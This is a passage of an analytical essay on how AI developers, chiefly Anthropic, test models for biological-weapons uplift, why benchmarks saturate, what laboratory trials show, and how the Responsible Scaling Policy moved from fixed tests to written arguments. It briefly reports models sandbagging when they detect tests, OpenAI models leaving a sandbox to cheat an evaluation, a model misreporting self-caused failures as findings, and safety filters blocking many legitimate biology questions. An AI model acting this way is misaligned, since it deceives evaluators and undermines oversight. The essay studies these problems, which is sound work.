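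Later results support the distinction. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*, gives that model 57.4%. The VCT could still track progress a year after it had stopped working as a safety test. Anthropic could have set a second, higher cut-off, but it would have needed some reason to think that a model scoring, say, 60% was dangerous and one scoring 50% was not. The human baseline gave no such reason, since the experts already scored far lower than the models.

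### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI developers had published about biological risk. By their count, automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The evaluations that were not public benchmarks were hard to assess because developers gave few details about scoring or elicitation. Sometimes this was to avoid spreading dangerous information, but they also left out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg added that companies have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay. Anthropic published the most, reporting ten evaluations for Opus 4 while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and only Anthropic stated cut-offs for individual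 tests. But outsiders did not know how o4-mini, a model of broadly similar ability, would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons argue that laboratory work depends on physical skills that people learn only by practice, and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. These tests do not fully answer either objection. Ho and Berg took both seriously but thought they could be overstated. Virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

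They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because the tests could not rule this out. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), likewise warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. Outside researchers have since tested this with human participants doing laboratory work.

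### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

By February 2026 Anthropic had the same problem with the next threshold, CBRN-4, which would require the stricter ASL-4 standard. Claude Opus 4.6 met or passed the cut-offs on all the CBRN-3 evaluations Anthropic still used except DNA screening, and Anthropic released it under ASL-3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the automated tests for CBRN-4 as "largely saturated" and no longer useful for ruling the capability out. Opus 4.6 passed the lower cut-off on all six tasks in a computational biology set, whereas Opus 4 had clearly stayed below it on four.

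Anthropic therefore relied mainly on trials with experts. In one, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological work, some using the model and others only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not generally judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists also tested the model on the whole process of developing a weapon. They found it useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but it presented plausible and implausible ideas with the same confidence.

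In another trial, PhD-level experts wrote protocols for a difficult virology task. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, with fewer failures indicating a more capable model.

| Model the experts used | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
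| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6, the newest model, did worse than Opus 4.5, but its users had less time. Groups with more days consistently made fewer critical errors, so the trial cannot show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful or the shorter time explains the result. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions may explain some of the gap.

Anthropic had also lowered the cut-off. It had previously treated fewer than 4.5 failures as an important warning sign, but after consulting experts it changed this to fewer than 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, which was on the safe side of both cut-offs, but it mattered two months later for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, experts using that model averaged 4.3 failures, which is below the old cut-off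 but well above the new one. Anthropic made the change before that result, and its reason is plausible, but nobody outside the company could easily check whether 1.8 was a better choice than 4.5.

Human evidence has remained central since then. The evaluation chapter of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview puts expert probing and uplift trials ahead of the automated tests. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, but judged it had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the decision on the later Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's case depended on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for novel weapons that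 MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

### Did the trigger work?

The activation of ASL-3 can be seen as a success for the policy. Anthropic only had to acknowledge that it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and the protections were ready on the day of release. Proving that the model was dangerous would have required a far more convincing trial than any the company had run. The evaluations were also useful because they distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. The benchmarks contributed little to this distinction, but the uplift trial, the virology tasks and the experts all supported it.

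The less favourable reading is that the tests no longer affected the decision. Anthropic had already planned to apply ASL-3, and several tests meant to rule out dangerous capabilities had failed to do so for both models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took this view of the later model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed that ASL-3 was the right level, but argued that formal tests no longer revealed much and that the system for deciding "has broken down". He added that every other company's was worse.

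The favourable reading fits Opus 4 better, and Mowshowitz's criticism fits Opus 4.6. The main difference is how hard it would have been to add safeguards when in doubt. In 2025 Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards prepared, so it could apply them without being sure they were needed. For CBRN-4, version 2.2 of its policy had not yet specified what the ASL-4 standard would contain. When automated tests failed to rule out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was below the threshold, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would have liked.

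That evidence was real, since experts using the model still made many serious errors. But a rule that requires stronger safeguards when there is doubt will be hard to follow if nobody has built those safeguards. How Anthropic handled its threshold for AI research ability supports this. Opus 4.6 had also roughly reached the cut-offs on the automated tests for that threshold, and Anthropic relied mostly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. But crossing the threshold would have required a risk report, which Anthropic was able to write, and it published one anyway.

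### The case for much harder tests

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence had predicted this situation. In its account, a model passes a knowledge test, so evaluators write questions that people cannot answer with a web search. When the model passes those, they test whether it can troubleshoot protocols, and then whether it can guide a beginner. Failure at any stage is reassuring, but success still leaves room for credible objections to the claim that the model is dangerous. The essay warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive action.

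The essay proposes starting from a test that would convince nearly everyone and working backwards. In its example, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a secure laboratory. Each would have $50,000 and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor, and the others would have only the internet. Specialists could supervise, and a trusted team could handle especially sensitive steps. The essay also recommends that companies and experts agree beforehand on which results would require action, because otherwise people can dispute the standard once they know the score.

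Such a trial would be expensive and might still be inconclusive. With 200 participants, the budgets alone would come to $10 million. Suppose five of the 100 people with the model succeeded and one of the 100 without it. If the model made no difference, six successes would still split at least that heavily towards the group with the model about one time in ten. Five successes might greatly worry a government, but the trial would not have shown that the model caused them. Ho and Berg also note that a laboratory study could exaggerate the danger by providing equipment that attackers would struggle to get, or understate it because real attackers may have more time and determination. They suggest running such studies perhaps every six months instead of for every model.

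The case for spending the money is stronger when the safeguards are burdensome. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate questions and to add a moderate amount of computing. If misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can mostly affect innocent users. Suppose 100 of a million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 5,000 legitimate questions, or 98% of everything it stopped. The burden has become more visible since Opus 4. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a model released in June 2026, thezvi complained that a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

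Harder tests could also show when safeguards are unnecessary. Anthropic had said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it found the model below the threshold. Only the model's failure on a harder test than those it had already passed could have justified removing the protections.

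## Biology tests compared with laboratory work

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 measured how well people could plan on paper. In February 2026, two research groups published larger studies of how much models from the same period, including Opus 4, help beginners in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI models did far better than those without on problems solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave people eight weeks in a real laboratory and found no significant difference between those with and without AI models in how many completed the main series of tasks.

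| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Success means | A correct answer | Physical samples that meet set standards for three tasks |
| Success without a model | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
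| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Large gains at the computer

Participants in the computer study worked on questions from eight benchmarks. Those with AI could consult several models and check one against another. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate than the others, but the figure is a ratio of odds:

odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure

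A 5% chance of success means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an 18% chance, which is 3.6 times the original. The ends of the interval correspond to about 12% and 27%, so accuracy more than doubled even at the lower end.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with assistance, above the 22.2% that expert virologists scored using only the internet. Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

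On one benchmark, a long virology design task, the models made no clear difference. People without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, which they suspect removed most of the need for help. This explanation is tentative because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If it is right, uplift depends heavily on what other materials people have.

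Ten people without a scientific background produced all the short-answer results. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and typically did one programming task each. The ten alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in individual ability, and the effect was large. But results from ten people are weak evidence for a claim about novices in general, and some participants in the study had tested AI models before.

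### Little difference at the bench

For the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

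Participants received a goal for each task but no teaching or protocol. They had to work out the method and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The five tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many participants completed three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

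Four people who used models completed all three tasks, compared with five who worked without them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the models' developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Its involvement calls for some caution about the reassuring result, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began.

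The models were of some use. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them.

### What the intervals leave open

The risk ratio in the laboratory trial is the completion rate of people with a model divided by the rate of people without one. If 6.6% of people finish without a model, an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 means that between 1.6% and 17% might finish with one. The result is compatible with models lowering the completion rate and with models more than doubling it.

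The interval is wide because few participants finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

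The upper limit of 2.62 is also just below the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable for Opus 4. This comparison offers limited reassurance because Anthropic's figure was a ratio of scores for written plans, and nobody has shown that the same ratio in laboratory work is equally dangerous.

The computer study's interval, expressed as a ratio of success rates, is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory estimate for a typical task. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies, though they differed in their participants as well as their tasks.

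### Why help on paper may not reach the bench

Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include all the necessary details. A beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the computer study, assisted participants who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A laboratory mistake can also do more harm than losing one mark on a benchmark, since a wrong choice of materials can waste days before anyone notices.

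Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

Manual skill explains only part of the difficulty, because the models also failed at written work of a kind that their benchmark scores suggested they could do. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because it depends on technique that people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it without AI. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, and a large part of that task is desk work, choosing the right sequences and materials. The models often got these wrong. People using them submitted their first orders sooner, but asked for the correct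 materials about as often as everyone else.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written after an incident in July 2026, offers a way to think about what such studies cover. It pictures a harmful outcome as a gate, and an actor's skills, money, materials and contacts as a ladder towards it. AI can add rungs, but how much that matters depends on which ones the actor already has. On this view an evaluation should establish:

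- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

CSIS cites a British study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task. Writing a protocol is only one step in the work. The laboratory trial tested several more steps, but the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. A real novice would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials and complete the whole project.

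The trial also leaves out trained people, for whom the missing steps may be quite different. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The work required experts, a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of screening, so it is poor evidence about novices. But a threshold for helping experts needs this sort of evidence, which a trial with undergraduates cannot provide.

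### How far the results apply to models of late 2026

Both studies used models from around mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the laboratory trial, and participants got access to them partway through. As of December 2026, the leading models are several generations newer.

Better models should make fewer errors in choosing sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that had already reduced these errors, and they expect people to become more skilled at using AI. The advantage of a video demonstration and the need to keep cells alive for weeks depend less on how capable the model is. I would therefore not be surprised by any increase in uplift, but its size is an open question.

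Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A developer could not reasonably clear a model released in late 2026 on the grounds that novices using Opus 4 and o3 struggled in the summer of 2025. The computer study is also dated, and it probably understates what its participants could do now, since they would have stronger models to consult.

### The same gap in office work

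Epoch AI found a similar mismatch in work outside the laboratory. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard they apply to each other's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In November, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a gap had opened between the leaders' successors, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which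 combines many benchmarks into a single number.

A combined score can hide differences even between benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167, and its overall lead came from other areas, including a record 170 in mathematics. A regulator who ranked models by a combined score, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested for the EU, would miss Astra's lower score in software engineering.

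Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, while much office work depends on judging what somebody wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user meant. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits Epoch's result.

A handful of tasks from one organisation cannot show how two models compare at work in general. The percentages also don't measure how much of a job a model can do, because models may be meeting the easier requirements and failing the harder ones. Even a test based on real work needs new tasks as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average leaves out work that AI can already do.

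### When scores understate ability

So far the tests have made models look more useful than they were. Weak elicitation makes them look less useful, as in the computer study. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. Many participants would have done better by copying the best model's answer.

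People using a model sometimes outscore the model alone, however. On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should therefore test the model both alone and with human users, and use the higher score.

In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people who had access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Extra use may not help, or people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

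Refusals can also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero when they tested models alone on the long virology task. Refusals do not seem to have hindered the participants much, since 89.6% of those with models did not indicate any difficulty with safeguards, though some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

A small computing budget has a similar effect, because it limits how long a model can work and how often it can try. If attempts are independent, then:

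chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Twenty attempts take little time in much of hacking, but far longer in a laboratory where each one takes a week.

In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Human evaluators can also mistake the effects of a low token budget for limits in a model's capabilities.

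A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to correct for. Test questions tend to be tidier than ordinary requests, and a model that detects this may refuse more often, try less hard or behave more carefully than usual. Its score then shows only how it behaves when it detects a test. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging and skill at pleasing AI graders among the concerns for users of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model can also score too high by cheating. In the July 2026 incident that CSIS describes, OpenAI models left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their answers would have been poor evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, even though the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability.

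Better prompts and tools help only if the model is trying. To check this, evaluators can compare its results on obvious tests with its performance on similar work in ordinary use. A large difference would be a warning, but finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised that it was being evaluated in both cases.

### Validating a test for each kind of system

Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark score supports a claim about a capability only if someone has validated the benchmark for the system being tested. The same test can justify different conclusions about systems with different "optimisation histories", meaning what they were trained on and rewarded for.

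A virologist who scores well on the Virology Capabilities Test has probably learned the answers by doing experiments, so the score is some evidence of their laboratory skill. A language model may have learned the same answers from text, so its score, or that of a novice using it, may be weaker evidence of that skill. Novices assisted by language models outscored expert virologists on this test in the computer study, but only 5.2% of a similar group completed the three main tasks in the laboratory trial. The higher test scores therefore do not establish that assisted novices could outperform virologists in a laboratory. The trial had no expert group, so the comparison is indirect.

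Schmon also treats saturation as evidence about whether a test is still valid, not just as a sign that researchers need a harder one. His examples are MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). If models get top scores on a programming test but still can't do a programmer's job, their scores no longer indicate whether they can do the job. Harder questions of the same kind may not fix this. But saturation alone cannot show that a test has this problem, because models also get top scores when they have mastered the skill. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only with an outside measure, such as a laboratory trial or Epoch's office tasks.

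Taken strictly, the argument would make benchmarks almost unusable for safety decisions, since every new model has a new training history and nobody can run a laboratory trial for each one. Schmon's practical proposal is milder and asks that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" setting out the assumptions behind applying the test to a new system. A developer that uses a benchmark to clear a model could do the same, explaining why a test that was informative about last year's model is still informative about this one.

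### Different margins for different errors

When a developer relies on a low score to clear a model, the main risk is that the score understates the model's ability. Suppose that models become dangerous at about 60% on some test, and that users typically get up to 15 points more out of a model than its testers did. The developer should then clear only models that score below 45%. This margin works if the developer knows roughly how far scores fall short of ability. It is little use against a model that deliberately underperforms, because that model's score could fall short by any amount.

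A developer that wants to show that a model is dangerous has to consider that the test may overstate the danger. In the same example, a score of 60% would justify further investigation, but the laboratory trial suggests that people might still get little practical help from the model. A score between 45% and 60%, or even somewhat higher, does not settle whether the model is dangerous.

What to do then depends on the cost of each mistake. A simple rule is to apply a safeguard if:

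chance of danger > cost of an unneeded safeguard ÷ (cost of an unneeded safeguard + harm from a missing one)

If missing a needed safeguard, such as a filter, would be 50 times as bad as adding an unneeded one, the developer should add it once the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. An unneeded halt to development might be ten times as bad as an unneeded filter, in which case the chance of danger would have to exceed about 17% to justify a halt. These ratios are invented, and real ones are very uncertain, but they show why weak evidence can justify a filter without justifying a halt. They also mean that the laboratory result does not make Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 a mistake, because a trial that could easily have missed a doubling of the odds leaves well over a 2% chance that the model gives meaningful help.

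Larger trials would reduce the uncertainty, but they would be harder to run. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Even with smaller groups, Hong and colleagues scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. Their trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

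Researchers could learn more from each trial by recording progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, because final success is too rare to reveal much. They could also give participants the usual benchmarks before the laboratory work. If the benchmark results predicted who got further in the laboratory, developers would have some reason to use these cheaper tests between trials, at least until a new kind of model appeared.

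## Anthropic's policy: from fixed tests to written arguments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, relied on tests that the company had chosen in advance, whereas the current version relies mainly on written arguments about how much risk its models pose. In a post explaining its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it could not tell whether its models posed a high biological risk, partly because developers have often released stronger models by the time researchers finish a laboratory trial. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for most of the changes since the first version.

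### Fixed tests and a sixfold buffer

The 2023 policy specified the tests, an elicitation budget of 1% of compute, and a sixfold safety buffer. The tests had to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability. Anthropic reassessed its models after every fourfold increase, so a model that had only just passed would still be a 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) away from that ability at its next assessment.

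The margin works only if someone can predict how a model's abilities will change with more compute. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the margin, because its techniques could not support confident predictions, and that it had used rough predictions instead. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, which was probably right for the models of 2024.

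Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed all three fixed rules. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Elicitation had to match the effort Anthropic expected from real attackers, and informal estimates of future progress replaced the sixfold buffer. Anthropic also extended the maximum gap between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap had made teams run tests often instead of improving them.

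Under the fixed rules, a model that stayed below the cut-offs needed no extra safeguards, even if everyone suspected that the tests were too easy. Under the new policy, Anthropic had to explain why its evidence was good enough. When it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. But outsiders could no longer compare a score with a number fixed in advance to check whether the company had kept its promise.

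Anthropic loosened other rules too. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. From 2024 this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had first considered was dangerous enough to require those safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

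### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. One was a "zone of ambiguity" in the tests. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

The other reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's higher requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible". It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports a further justification. Anthropic had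 an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause.

Doubt about the tests is a good reason to replace cut-offs with arguments, but not to promise less. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could still promise to hold the model back until it knows. Only the argument about competitors supports weaker promises, and it depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and believing it suits the company's commercial interests.

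Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this wording. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version of the policy extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

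Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, an approach it had found "overly rigid". For each threshold, the policy now has one column for what the company plans to do itself and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do. The recommendations in the second column are mostly that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. The table summarises both columns as they stand in version 3.4.

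| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for well-resourced teams to develop novel ones | Apply safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
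| AI that could sabotage high-stakes work | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in regular reports | Argue that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings | Argue that state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

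Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Both promises depend on knowing a lot about other companies' models, which Anthropic expects it often won't.

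### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated AI research in several ways, which shows how hard it is to turn a worry into a measurable trigger. The worry is that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, every other danger may arrive before developers have tests and safeguards for it.

| Version | Wording, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
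| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The doubling refers to progress in overall AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all research staff, or a doubling of progress that seems likely to accelerate further |

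Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. For the second, it must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or compute, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

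Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. In general:

rate relative to baseline = log(yearly scale-up now) ÷ log(baseline yearly scale-up)

By this formula, an 18-fold scale-up is only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, although it might look like a doubling. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for the total scale-up to reach 81-fold. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace, so a company's research could become much faster without meeting the threshold.

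The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording left unclear. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to half its former rate because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI tools bring it back to the former rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this should not count, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI. The current wording requires progress to double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

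This makes sense if the aim is to detect what Anthropic calls "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors ever faster. The second comparison is also easier to check, since nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. But in this example half of a company's progress would come from AI, and its staff could lose track of what the systems were doing even if progress never accelerated. The separate threshold for sabotage covers only part of that danger. Anthropic concedes that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

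### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

The revised wording took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic applied it in its August *Risk Report* (2026), concluding that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest evaluations had saturated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR found a similar problem with public models, concluding in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

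METR, which saw an unredacted version of the August report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the report's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). With Anthropic's illustrative baseline, that is a 76-fold scale-up instead of an 81-fold one. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

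That difference is small compared with the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's wider study found recent progress to be roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. On the same ninefold baseline, that interval implies a yearly scale-up of between 17-fold and 729-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's study with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

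Anthropic announced its decision in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the future models it expected, not on what its current models had shown. Anthropic's view in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, was that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected progress.

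Acting on a forecast avoids one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks, which is that by the time a score shows research has sped up, the research behind the new model is already finished. But outsiders cannot check this forecast as they could a test result. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause, and the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced the decision.

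### Who checks the arguments

Written arguments let a developer turn to other evidence when a fixed test saturates, without rewriting the policy. But the developer also chooses the evidence, writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

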